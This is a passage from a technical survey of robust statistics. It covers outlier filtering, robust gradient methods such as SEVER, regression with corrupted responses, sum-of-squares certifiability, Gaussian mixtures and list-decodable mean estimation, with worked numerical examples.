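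2. Compute the covariance matrix and separate its d/2 top eigenvectors from the rest. The outliers cannot add much more than η to the variance in any of the lower d/2 directions, because they would then exceed their total. By an argument like the certificate's, the sample mean is accurate to order η in those directions.
3. Project the data onto the top d/2 eigenvectors and start again. When only one dimension is left, take the median.

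Starting from 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 14 halvings. Each halving leaves an error of order η, and these errors are orthogonal, so their squares add and the total error is of order η√log d. Ignoring constants, the √log d factor is about 3.6 when d = 10,000. Diakonikolas and Kane give this method's error as larger by a further factor of √log(1/η). The method was a great improvement on earlier fast estimators, whose error grew by a factor of √d, or 100 in this case, but the filter's error does not grow with d.

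The difference is larger for a Gaussian with unknown covariance. If its variance is at most 1 in every direction, Lai and colleagues estimate the mean with an error of about √(η log d), while Diakonikolas and colleagues get an error of order η, up to a power of log(1/η). But the method of Lai and colleagues covered a wider range of distributions from the start, including any with bounded fourth moments.

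### Lower running time and memory

Finding a top eigenvector takes about nd steps, roughly as many as reading the data. But the filter may need a number of rounds proportional to d, which gives about nd² steps in total. In 10,000 dimensions, it could take 10,000 times as long as computing the sample mean.

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced the running time to about nd, times logarithmic factors and a power of 1/η. Their algorithm starts from a guess ν for the mean and chooses weights for the data points that minimise the largest weighted average squared distance from ν along any direction. Finding these weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices.

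- If ν is close to the true mean, the minimum is small, and the weights give an accurate estimate.
- If ν is far away, no weights can make the minimum small, because the inliers themselves are far from ν in some direction. A companion problem, called the dual, reveals that direction and supplies a new guess that is closer by a constant factor.

A few guesses are enough, and each program has a special structure that allows a fast solution. Because of the power of 1/η, the gain is greatest when d is large and η is not too small.

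Earlier algorithms with dimension-independent error needed memory of at least order d² because they stored the whole data set. In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduced the requirement to d times a power of log(d/η), while reading each data point only once.

In simplified terms, the algorithm stores the filters instead of the data. A filter that removes points beyond a cut-off t along a direction v takes d+1 numbers to store. The computer applies the stored filters to each new point as it arrives and ignores the points they reject. After d rounds, the filters would take up about d² numbers, so the algorithm uses a newer kind of filter that needs only a polylogarithmic number of rounds.

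Using less memory requires more data, because each round needs fresh points. For sub-Gaussian data, the sample size rises from about d/η² to about d²/η². At η = 10% and d = 10,000, that is an increase from a million points to 10 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee also covers only contamination in total variation distance, not corruption by an adversary that sees the sample.

### What the filter has to know

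Deciding whether an eigenvalue is too large requires knowing how much the clean data would vary. The filter works when the covariance matrix of the clean data is known, because a linear transformation of the data turns that matrix into the identity. Oliveira and colleagues show that the scale can be unknown, as long as the clean variance is the same in every direction.

An upper bound on the variance is much less informative. Suppose the filter allows a variance of 1, but the clean data hardly vary in some direction. If η = 1%, outliers 10 units away in that direction add only 0.99 to the variance. The filter accepts them, and they move the mean by 0.1, about five times the error in the table for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance.

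For a Gaussian, the algorithm can avoid this loss by estimating the covariance first. Each entry of the covariance matrix is an average of products of two coordinates, so a filter can treat these products as new data in d² dimensions. The filter must then calculate how much the products should vary, which depends on the data's fourth moments. It can do this for a Gaussian because the covariance determines the fourth moments. But this approach needs about d²/η² points, as many as the streaming algorithm.

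Other distributions lack this relation between moments. Oliveira and colleagues report that if such a distribution's covariance is unknown, filtering and reweighting have an error of order √η, even when bounds on higher moments would allow a smaller one.

Most of the algorithms take the corruption rate η as an input, though Diakonikolas and colleagues show that one can try a range of values and select among the results. The early guarantees hold only for η below some small constant. Oliveira and colleagues prove a guarantee for when the fraction of data to be trimmed, which must be slightly larger than η, is below one third. Their simulations showed the same threshold.

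The proofs also allow choices that work poorly in practice. According to the 2018 paper, a direct implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic settings because its cut-offs were too conservative.

Finally, the sample has to be large enough for its covariance matrix to be informative. Even without corruption, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance of n Gaussian points in d dimensions is about (1 + √(d/n))², not the true value of 1. In 10,000 dimensions it is about 1.2 for a million points, 4 for 10,000 points and 17 for 1,000 points. With only 1,000 points, a filter that stopped only when this eigenvalue was near 1 would keep deleting good data.

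The mean can sometimes be estimated from fewer points than the dimension d suggests. In the analysis by Oliveira and colleagues, the sampling error depends on the effective rank, which is the sum of the variances over all perpendicular directions divided by the largest one. If the variance is 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 9,990, the effective rank is about 20. The sample can also be smaller if the mean has few non-zero coordinates. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts stable sets and the filter to this case by looking for excess variance only along directions that involve few coordinates.

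## Regression and model training with corrupted data

Training a model usually means finding the parameters that minimise its average loss on the data. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and moving the parameters the opposite way. The gradient is a mean of vectors, one from each data point, so an algorithm that can estimate a mean from corrupted data can also estimate the gradient and train the model.

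In linear regression, each data point has an input x with d coordinates and a response y, and the model predicts y as w·x, where w is a vector of d parameters. If the loss is ½(w·x − y)², a point's gradient is x(w·x − y), the input times the prediction error.

Suppose the clean inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance in 10,000 dimensions, and the response is the input's component along some direction v plus noise of variance 1. The true slope along v is 1. An adversary plants 10% of the data, giving each false point a component of 10 along v, ordinary values in all other directions, and a response of −10. With unlimited data, least squares gives a slope of −0.83 along v.

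These outliers can be detected from their gradients, but not from their input lengths or prediction errors. Their inputs have length about 100.5, compared with 100 for the inliers. Their prediction errors are only 1.7, because the fit has moved towards them, and 43% of the inliers have larger errors. Along v, the inliers' gradients average −1.8 and each outlier's is 16.5. These cancel in the overall mean, but they raise the variance along v to 37, compared with about 4 in every other direction. Discarding every point whose gradient along v exceeds 15 in size removes all the outliers and about one inlier in 200, and refitting gives a slope of 0.99.

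(A filter on the inputs alone would also find these outliers, but it would miss an adversary who changed only the responses.)

### A robust mean at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, put a robust mean estimator inside gradient descent:

1. Split the data into batches, one for each step.
2. Compute the gradient of every point in the next batch at the current parameters.
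3. Estimate the mean of these gradients robustly.
4. Move the parameters against the estimated mean, and return to step 2.

The separate batches simplify the proof, and the authors expect that the method can do without them.

The guarantee requires the expected loss on clean data to curve upwards in every direction, with curvature between two positive numbers τ₁ and τ₂. It also requires the error of the gradient estimate to be at most αr + β, where r is the distance from the best parameters. If α is below τ₁ and the step size is 2/(τ₁ + τ₂), the distance after t steps is at most

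κᵗ × (initial distance) + β/(1−κ), where κ = (τ₂ − τ₁ + 2α)/(τ₂ + τ₁) < 1.

For linear regression with identity covariance, both curvatures are 1 and κ equals α. An exact gradient would reach the right answer in one step, and an inexact one with α = 0.5 roughly halves the distance to it with each step, until the β term dominates the error.

The error of the gradient estimate depends on r because the clean gradients vary more when the fit is bad. If the noise in the responses has standard deviation σ, the gradients' standard deviation in any direction is of order r + σ, and a good robust mean estimate has an error of order √η(r + σ). As r shrinks, the estimates improve, and the final error is of order σ√η however large the true parameters are. The true parameters can also be estimated directly with a robust mean of yx when the covariance is the identity, but this amounts to a single gradient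 step from zero, so the error grows with the size of the true parameter vector.

Prasad and colleagues used Lai and colleagues' mean estimator, whose error grows slowly with dimension. The resulting regression error is therefore of order σ√(η log d), and the guarantee holds only for corruption rates below about 1/log d. A better mean estimator would improve both bounds.

### SEVER

Running a filter costs more than an ordinary gradient step, and most runs remove nothing. SEVER, an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, introduced, therefore trains the model to completion before it looks for outliers:

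1. Run any standard learning algorithm on the current data to get parameters w.
2. Compute each point's gradient at w.
3. Run one round of the filter on these gradients, with the random cut-off designed for data of bounded covariance.
4. If the filter removes nothing, return w. Otherwise return to step 1 with the remaining data.

At the end of training, the mean gradient of the corrupted data is close to zero. If the filter then removes no points, the variance certificate applies to the gradients, so the mean gradient of the clean distribution must also be close to zero. If it removes points, the next fit uses cleaner data.

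The guarantee holds if there is a number s such that, at every possible w, the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction and their sample mean is within s√η of the true mean. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the true gradient has length of order s√η, apart from any error in the learning algorithm itself. This bound does not grow with the dimension.

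How close a small gradient brings the expected loss to its minimum depends on the loss function. If the loss is convex and the allowed parameters lie within a ball of radius r, the expected loss is within order s√η·r of the minimum. If the loss also has curvature of at least ξ everywhere, the excess over the minimum is only of order s²η/ξ. For the logistic and hinge losses, which are common in classification, the excess is of order η^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and η^(1/4) is about 0.3 at 1% corruption.

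For linear regression with noise of variance 1 and inputs with bounded fourth moments, SEVER's parameter error is of order √η. But the proof requires about d⁵/η² data points. In 100 dimensions (d = 100) with 1% of the data corrupted (η = 0.01), that is 10¹⁴ points, whereas a million suffice to estimate a Gaussian mean.

### Where the reduction weakens

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, SEVER guarantees only an approximate critical point, where the gradient is nearly zero. Such a point may be a poor local minimum or not a minimum. The guarantee for the method of Prasad and colleagues doesn't cover these losses, because it requires the loss to curve upwards.

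The other assumptions are also hard for a neural network to meet. The bound on the gradients' spread must hold at every setting of the parameters, including bad ones that training might pass through. The guarantee also needs more data points than parameters, because d is now the number of parameters, and many networks do not meet this condition. Diakonikolas and colleagues list neural networks among the models to which SEVER applies, but their main experiments use ridge regression and support vector machines, which are both convex.

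Phase retrieval, a problem from optics and crystallography, is a better-understood non-convex case. The task is to recover a signal z from noisy values of (a·z)², where a is a known random vector that differs for each measurement. The zero vector is a critical point of the squared loss for every signal, so an algorithm that guarantees only a small gradient could return zero. But the loss curves upwards near z and −z, and robust gradient descent works if it starts near either one.

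Finding such a starting point from corrupted data is the hard part. The vectors ya, where y is the measured value, vary most along the direction of the signal, but the first robust method for estimating this direction took exponential time. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (Das and Batra, 2026) reduced this to polynomial time by limiting the influence of very long vectors before filtering. With noise of standard deviation σ, the final error is of order σ√η/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of the signal. The proof uses the special structure of phase retrieval to find the starting point, and there is no comparable shortcut for a general neural network.

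### The best possible error in linear regression

Robust gradients do not always give the smallest possible error, even for convex problems. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) derives robust regression from robust gradient estimation but notes that the result is not necessarily optimal.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and Huber's adversary can plant both inputs and responses. The smallest possible error is then of order

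σ(√(d/n) + η).

With σ = 1 and 1% corruption, the second term is 0.01, while SEVER's √η is 0.1. Maximising regression depth, the regression analogue of Tukey depth, reaches the optimal error but takes too long in high dimensions.

According to *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the first efficient algorithm for robust linear regression with nearly optimal error and a modest sample size came from *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018), and it withstands strong contamination. A 2023 algorithm reaches the optimal order against Huber's adversary in nearly linear time. There is therefore no significant information–computation gap unless the covariance of the inputs is unknown.

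### Clean inputs and corrupted responses

In many data sets, the inputs are more reliable than the responses. For example, a laboratory may control the dose of a drug exactly but measure its effect inaccurately. In April 2026, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues studied this case for Gaussian inputs. In their model, each response is false with probability η, and an adversary may choose the false value after seeing the input.

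With unlimited computing, the best possible error is of order

σ(√(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e)).

For a fixed η, this tends to zero as n/d grows, which is impossible when the inputs may also be corrupted. A lower bound published in 2020 seemed to rule out such convergence, but its proof used an adversary that also altered the distribution of the inputs.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension, where the task is to estimate a slope. Median regression chooses the slope that minimises the sum of absolute prediction errors. At any input x, an adversary who controls 10% of the responses can shift their median by about 0.14σ. A vertical shift of that size changes the slope by 0.14σ at x = 1, but only 0.035σ at x = 4. Points far from zero therefore determine the slope more reliably.

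The estimator discards every point with |x| below a cut-off t and applies median regression to the rest. With η = 0.1, the adversary can move the slope by 0.11σ if all the data are used, but by only 0.042σ if t = 3. About 2,700 points out of a million remain at this cut-off, so the sampling error rises from about 0.001σ to 0.008σ, but this increase is much smaller than the reduction in the adversary's effect. More data allow a higher cut-off, which reduces the error further.

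This reverses the usual practice in robust statistics, which is to treat extreme points with suspicion. It works only because the inputs are clean. An adversary who could corrupt the inputs would put false points far out, where they would have the most influence.

Adding data reduces the corruption term slowly. In 100 dimensions with 10% corruption, going from a million points to a trillion only halves it. Inputs with heavier tails help more, because they supply more extreme points. With Laplace tails, the corruption term is divided by the logarithm itself instead of its square root.

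The result also depends on the corruption being spread evenly. Only 0.27% of Gaussian inputs lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so an adversary who could choose which 10% of responses to falsify could falsify the responses for all of those inputs. Clean inputs then give no advantage, as the third row of the table shows.

| What the adversary controls | Order of the best possible error |
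|---|---|
| Noise in the responses, without regard to the inputs | σ√(d/n)/(1−η) |
| Responses, with the same probability η at every input | σ(√(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e)) |
| Responses, at rate η on average but concentrated on chosen inputs | σ(√(d/n) + η) |
| Inputs and responses (Huber contamination) | σ(√(d/n) + η) |

In high dimensions, keeping only the longest inputs does not work, because nearly all of them have length close to √d. The optimal estimator applies the cut-off in each direction v, using only points for which |v·x| is at least t. It then chooses the parameters with the greatest regression depth, counted over these points. A point that is not extreme in most directions is still extreme in a few, so every point can contribute. But the estimator has to search all directions, which takes exponential time.

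Ordinary median regression is fast because it is a linear program, and its error is of order σ(√(d/n) + η). Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can reduce the ση term to a smaller order. Their evidence concerns statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. To reach an error of σδ, with δ well below η, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them would take about d^(c(η/δ)²) data points, for some constant c. The low-degree method, which applies to algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, gives a similar bound.

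With unlimited computation, about (d/η²)·e^((η/δ)²) points are enough. Suppose d = 100, η = 0.1 and the goal is to divide the corruption term by three. If every unspecified constant were 1, an algorithm with unlimited computation would need about 80 million points and an SQ algorithm would need 10¹⁸. The true constants could change these figures greatly, but as the target error falls, the number of points the efficient algorithm needs grows as an ever higher power of d. Clean inputs therefore make the problem easier in principle, but apparently not for any practical algorithm.

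### Trajectories and human preferences

All these guarantees assume that the clean data points are independent, which the successive states of a machine or an economy are not. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, October 2026) studies systems in which each state is a fixed matrix A times the previous state, plus noise, and an adversary alters a fraction η of the states in a single recorded trajectory. Each altered state corrupts two equations, the one where it is the response and the one where it is the input. The estimator fits A together with a correction to each equation, and penalises the corrections so that most are zero. If A has k non-zero entries, the state has d dimensions and the trajectory has T states, the error is of order √(k/T) + √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The second term grows with the dimension, and is 1 in 100 dimensions with 1% corruption. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi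 think this is probably near the limit for estimating A and the corrections together, but not for estimating A alone. The proof requires that the adversary choose which times to corrupt without seeing the data, and that the system settle down when undisturbed.

Human preferences are another source of unreliable data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an AI system's behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to earn high reward. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary inspect a fixed set of comparisons and alter any fraction η of them, both the choices and the recorded behaviours. The method first filters the behaviours, then alternates between keeping the fraction 1−η of comparisons that best fit the current reward model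 and refitting the model to those. A corruption-robust reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the fitted reward. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the bound on the loss in performance is nearly proportional to η. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it is of order √η or η^(1/4), which are 0.1 and about 0.3 at 1% corruption. All these bounds also grow with the number of features and the length of the task. The theory assumes that rewards and the system's dynamics are linear in known features, and Mandal and colleagues leave its extension to the fine-tuning of large language models as an open problem.

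## Sum-of-squares methods and estimation when most data are bad

The filter and SEVER look for excess variance, so whoever runs them must know how much the clean data should vary. For example, a filter that allows a variance of 1 misses outliers that make up 1% of the data and lie 10 units away in a direction where the clean data hardly vary.

These outliers show up in a higher moment. For an even number m, the m-th moment in a direction v is the average of (v·(x − μ))^m, where μ is the mean. The variance is the second moment. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is always 3 times the square of its variance. In the example it is 98 times the square, because fourth powers give distant points far more weight than squares do.

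Bounds on higher moments also allow a smaller error. If the clean data's m-th moment is at most 1 in every direction, outliers making up a fraction η of the data can lie only about η^(−1/m) from the mean before the moment rises noticeably. At that distance, they move the mean by about η × η^(−1/m) = η^(1−1/m). For η = 1%, this is 0.1 when m = 2, 0.032 when m = 4 and 0.018 when m = 8.

To benefit from this, an algorithm has to check the moment in every direction. One eigenvalue calculation does this for the variance, but no comparable method exists for the fourth moment. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) note in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* that finding its largest value almost exactly is NP-hard. Even approximating it within a constant factor takes more than polynomial time under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain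 logical puzzles take exponential time to solve.

### Proofs made of squares

These hardness results concern arbitrary data. For many well-behaved distributions, a short algebraic proof bounds the moment in all directions at once. The proof relies on the fact that squares are never negative, so if one polynomial minus another is a sum of squares, the first is at least as large as the second everywhere.

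Suppose each data point has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the direction (a, b), the fourth moment is a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴. The following identity proves that it is at most 2 whenever a² + b² = 1:

2(a² + b²)² − (a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴) = (a² − b²)²

With d such coordinates and a direction v, the fourth moment is at most 3, because

3(v₁² + … + v_d²)² − (fourth moment) = 2v₁⁴ + … + 2v_d⁴.

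A computer can search for these proofs with a semidefinite program. In the two-dimensional example, it lists the products a², ab and b² and looks for a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix that combines them into the desired polynomial. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when one of these matrices has no negative eigenvalue.

For the m-th moment in d dimensions, the matrix has a row for every product of m/2 coordinates, so the program's size is d^O(m). For fourth moments, the matrix has 5,050 rows in 100 dimensions and 50 million in 10,000 dimensions.

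The search can fail even when the bound is true, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Researchers call a distribution certifiably bounded if its moment bound has a sum-of-squares proof.

### From a proof to an algorithm

Two papers independently turned such proofs into robust estimators in November 2017. Kothari and Steurer's method, in *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017), searches for a plausible clean sample, meaning a set of n points that satisfies the moment bound and agrees with the observed data in all but ηn places.

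For example, an adversary might take a sample of 100 numbers, half of them −1 and half +1, and change one −1 to 30. The algorithm may change one number, and the resulting sample must have a fourth moment of at most 3. With the 30 in place the fourth moment is nearly 8,000, so the algorithm has to replace it. The replacement can be no larger than about 3.8 in absolute value, so every acceptable sample has a mean within 0.05 of the true value, 0, even if the algorithm doesn't recover the missing −1.

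The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. The candidate and the true clean sample each differ from the observed data in at most ηn points, so they differ from each other in at most 2ηn. Suppose both have m-th moments of at most B^m in every direction. By Hölder's inequality, a fraction ρ of either sample's points, measured from that sample's mean, can contribute at most Bρ^(1−1/m) to the mean. The two means are therefore at most about 2B(2η)^(1−1/m) apart. With η = 1% and a fourth moment of at most 3, this bound is 0.14 in any dimension.

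Trying every candidate would take exponential time. The efficient version works as follows:

1. Treat the candidate's points as unknowns. Add an unknown w for each data point, with the equation w² = w, so that w is 1 if the candidate keeps the point and 0 if it may replace it.
2. Require a sum-of-squares proof of the moment bound, and treat the coefficients of that proof as unknowns too. This replaces infinitely many conditions, one for each direction, with finitely many equations.
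3. Instead of solving the equations, which is hard, use a semidefinite program to find plausible averages for all low-degree products of the unknowns. These averages must respect the equations, and the average of any square must not be negative.
4. Return the average that the program assigns to the candidate's mean.

The averages obey every inequality that has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof from the equations, even if they don't come from any real set of solutions. Hölder's inequality has such a proof, so the argument that the two means are close also applies to the program's output.

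### Error and cost

Kothari and Steurer's conditions compare each moment with the candidate's own variance, so the algorithm does not need to know the scale of the data. If the required proofs exist for the clean data, the algorithm estimates the mean in every direction to within order √m·η^(1−1/m) standard deviations, and the variance to within a relative error of order m·η^(1−2/m). For m = 4 and η = 1%, ignoring constants and the factors of m, these errors are 0.03 standard deviations and 10%. Kothari and Steurer also construct pairs of distributions that no estimator can tell apart, showing that the order of the error is optimal.

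*Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* (Hopkins and Li, 2017) obtains error η^(1−1/m) from d^O(m) data points in d^O(m²) time. If it needed exactly d^m points, then 100 dimensions would require 10⁸ points for m = 4 and 10¹⁶ for m = 8.

Because of the factor √m, using higher moments stops helping beyond a certain m. At η = 1%, √m·η^(1−1/m) is 0.14 for m = 2, 0.063 for m = 4 and 0.050 for m = 8, then rises after about m = 10. Choosing m in proportion to log(1/η) gives an error of order η√log(1/η), the best possible for sub-Gaussian data. The running time is then d^O(log²(1/η)), which is no longer polynomial if η can be arbitrarily small.

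### Which data have the required proofs

The 2017 papers found proofs for sub-Gaussian distributions with independent coordinates or with rotational symmetry. *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (Kothari and Steinhardt, 2017) added proofs for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that any function that changes slowly from point to point has small variance. Many sub-Gaussian distributions meet none of these conditions.

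*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) showed that the required proofs exist for every sub-Gaussian distribution and every even m. The best polynomial-time error for general sub-Gaussian data had been √η, no better than for data with only bounded variance. The theorem lowers it to η^(1−1/m) for any fixed m and also improves algorithms for regression, covariance estimation and clustering.

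Many specialists had expected the opposite. Under the small set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a graph problem, some distributions satisfy sub-Gaussian bounds on any fixed number of moments but have no sum-of-squares proof of even the fourth-moment bound. This obstacle does not affect the theorem because it assumes sub-Gaussian data, which satisfy bounds on all their moments.

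The 2024 argument shows that a sum-of-squares proof exists without constructing the squares. If no such proof existed, some set of plausible averages, like those in step 3, would violate the moment bound. A theorem of Michel Talagrand on random processes implies that sub-Gaussian data can violate the bound by at most a constant factor more than Gaussian data can. Gaussian data have the required proofs, so no violation is possible once the bound is loosened by that factor. An algorithm does not need the squares in advance, because the semidefinite program finds them.

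*On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, October 2026) extended the result to log-concave distributions, some of which, such as the exponential and Laplace, have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The error is of order m·η^(1−1/m). Earlier certificates for moments above the fourth lost a factor of order (log d)^(1/4), which is only 1.7 in 10,000 dimensions, so the gain is mainly theoretical. Storozhenko also reports that the AI model GPT-6 Pro could produce a proof from a single prompt, using the same key ingredient, and that the final version adopts a simplification the model suggested.

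Much less is possible if nothing is known beyond a bound on the m-th moment. For m = 4, Hopkins and Tiegel achieve an error of order η^(3/4)·d^(1/8), the first improvement on √η for such data. In 10,000 dimensions, this bound is smaller than √η only when η is below 1%. At η = 0.01%, it is about 0.003, compared with 0.01 from a bound on the variance alone.

The large samples may be unavoidable for fast algorithms. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues cite evidence that an SQ algorithm needs d^Ω(m) data points to reach an error of η^(1−1/m) on sub-Gaussian data, though about d/η² points suffice with unlimited computation. Gaussian data with identity covariance are an exception, because the filter reaches an error of η√log(1/η) on them without checking higher moments.

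### Mixtures of Gaussians

Data often come from several groups. In a Gaussian mixture, each point comes from one of k Gaussians, and the task is to recover all k distributions. If their centres are far apart, an algorithm can group the points by distance.

For k clusters in k dimensions, each with identity covariance, two points from the same cluster have a squared distance of about 2k, with random variation of order √k. If two clusters have centres Δ apart, the squared distance between a point from one and a point from the other is larger by Δ² on average. Distances can therefore be used to identify the clusters only when Δ is at least of order k^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 clusters. With unlimited computing, a separation of order √log k, or about 3 for the same number of clusters, is enough.

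According to Hopkins and Li, no fast algorithm had improved on a cluster separation of k^(1/4) for nearly 20 years. Their method looks for a group of n/k points whose m-th moment is small in every direction. If a share s of the group came from a second cluster whose centre was a distance Δ away, the moment along the line between the two centres would be about sΔ^m. Bounding the moment therefore keeps s below order 1/Δ^m, which is less than 1/k when Δ is well above k^(1/m). With more moments, the algorithm can handle a separation of k^γ for any fixed γ > 0, in (dk)^O(1/γ²) time. The 2024 theorem extends this to clusters with any sub-Gaussian distribution.

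Clustering by centres fails when Gaussians overlap, for example when two share a centre and differ only in covariance. *Robust Learning of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kane, July 2020) gave the first efficient robust algorithm for an equal mixture of two arbitrary Gaussians. Its error in total variation distance is at most a constant times a fixed power of η.

Two papers soon extended robust learning to mixtures of more than two Gaussians. *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) covers any constant number of Gaussians, if the weights meet mild conditions and no two components are nearly identical. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (Bakshi, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) covers mixtures of k arbitrary Gaussians, for any fixed k. Its algorithm uses sum-of-squares proofs to separate the components that are far apart, then recovers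 the rest from an array of higher moments.

The number of components, k, has to stay small. Hopkins and Li cite a proof that recovering the parameters of overlapping Gaussians can require exponentially many samples in k, even when the data are clean.

### When most of the data are bad

If we want only one of ten equal clusters, the other 90% of the data are outliers. An algorithm that finds all ten clusters still finds the right one, so data can be useful even when most of them are bad.

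When most of the data are bad, an algorithm cannot guarantee that a single estimate will be accurate. Suppose one of ten distant clusters is genuine and an adversary made the other nine by shifting exact copies of it. No algorithm can determine which cluster is the original, and the error from a wrong guess can be arbitrarily large. But a list of all ten centres contains the right one.

In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, the algorithm must return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate. Let α = 1−η be the fraction of good data, so α = 10% in this example.

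An adversary might try to create many more plausible centres by making the clusters overlap. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, sketch a short proof that this cannot succeed for Gaussians with identity covariance if the centres must be far apart:

- Call a centre plausible if the data could contain a fraction α of points from a Gaussian around it. Take any set of plausible centres at least 10√log(1/α) apart.
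- Assign each place to its nearest centre. Since the centres are far apart, at least half of each Gaussian lies in its own region.
- Each region therefore contains at least a fraction α/2 of the data. The regions do not overlap, so there can be at most 2/α of them.

With 10% good data, this allows at most 20 centres. If an algorithm keeps adding plausible centres until every remaining one is within 10√log(1/α) of a centre already chosen, one of its choices must be within that distance of the true mean. A list of order 1/(1−η) candidates is therefore enough, but finding it by exhaustive search is slow.

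### A fast algorithm and its limits

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, gave the first efficient algorithm for this task in high dimensions. It relies on the fact that bad data resembling the good data can do little harm, while very different data form clusters of their own. In outline:

1. Give every data point its own estimate of the unknown parameters. Choose estimates that fit the points well, with a penalty that keeps them all inside a small ellipsoid.
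2. If the total cost is higher than good data could produce, use the dual of this convex problem to find the points responsible, reduce their influence and repeat step 1.
3. Group the remaining estimates into clusters and return one candidate from each.

If the good data have variance at most 1 in every direction, some candidate is within 1/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but must solve large convex programs. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) reduces the time to nd/α steps, up to logarithmic factors, with an error of nearly the same order.

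When 1/α is larger than a constant multiple of d, the algorithm in that paper can find candidates for the mean by random sampling alone. At least a fraction α/2 of the data lie within √(2d) of the true mean, and in this case √(2d) is at most of order 1/√α. A random sample of order 1/α points, up to a logarithmic factor, therefore almost certainly contains good candidates, and the algorithm can reduce the sample to a list of at most 3/α candidates.

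Stronger assumptions about the good data allow a smaller error. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart established the limits for Gaussian data and for data with m bounded moments in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017). The table gives these limits for short lists, omitting constants.

| Assumption on the good data | Order of the smallest possible error | With 10% good data | With 1% good data |
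|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | 1/√α | 3.2 | 10 |
| Bounded fourth moments | α^(−1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian, identity covariance | √log(1/α) | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Sum-of-squares algorithms come close to these limits. For sub-Gaussian data, the algorithm in the 2024 theorem outputs a list of order 1/α candidates with an error of order √m·α^(−1/m), down from about 1/√α before. It again needs d^O(m) points. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues cite evidence that this is roughly the best an efficient algorithm can do, even when the good data are Gaussian.

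A polynomial bound can still be impractical. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) estimates means in time d^O(max(m, 1/α⁴)). At α = 10%, 1/α⁴ is 10,000, which makes the exponent too large for practical use.

### Longer lists and a little trusted data

An error above 1 is large for data with variance 1, but a longer list can reduce it. The Gaussian case shows how long the list must be. Suppose half of the observed data follow a standard Gaussian. A second Gaussian, with its mean shifted by r and scaled down to a fraction α of the data, fits almost entirely under the first one's density. Only about e^(−log²(1/α)/(2r²)) of its mass lies above that density, in the far tail. The adversary must plant data to account for this excess, and can do so for roughly e^(log²(1/α)/(2r²)) different shifts in perpendicular directions. All of those means are then plausible, so a list that guarantees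 an error well below r must include an estimate near each one.

Chen and colleagues proved that a list of this length is also sufficient, up to a constant in the exponent. For an error of r, its length is

exp(O(log²(1/α)/r²)),

which does not depend on the dimension. With 25% good data, and if the hidden constant were 1, the list would need about 7 candidates for an error of 1, about 2,200 for 0.5 and 10⁸³ for 0.1. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in d when α and r are fixed, but the power of d grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

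About log L verified data points are enough to identify the right candidate among L. Charikar and colleagues call learning with a small verified sample the semi-verified model, and suggest it for large crowdsourced data sets and unreliable sensors, where somebody can check a few data points carefully.

Suppose d = 10,000 and the list has 20 candidates. The average of ten trusted points differs from the true mean by about √(10,000/10) ≈ 32. But to compare two candidates, an algorithm needs only the component of that average along the line between them, where the error is typically 0.32. There are only 190 pairs, so the algorithm is unlikely to reject a good candidate in favour of a much worse one.

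Trusted data can also be used to select from the longer lists. To reach an error of r, the method of Chen and colleagues needs on the order of log²(1/α)/r⁴ trusted points. With 25% good data, r = 0.5 and d = 10,000, that is about 31 points, ignoring constants, while using trusted data alone would require about d/r² = 40,000. But the untrusted data set must be much larger, because its size grows as d raised to a power proportional to log L.

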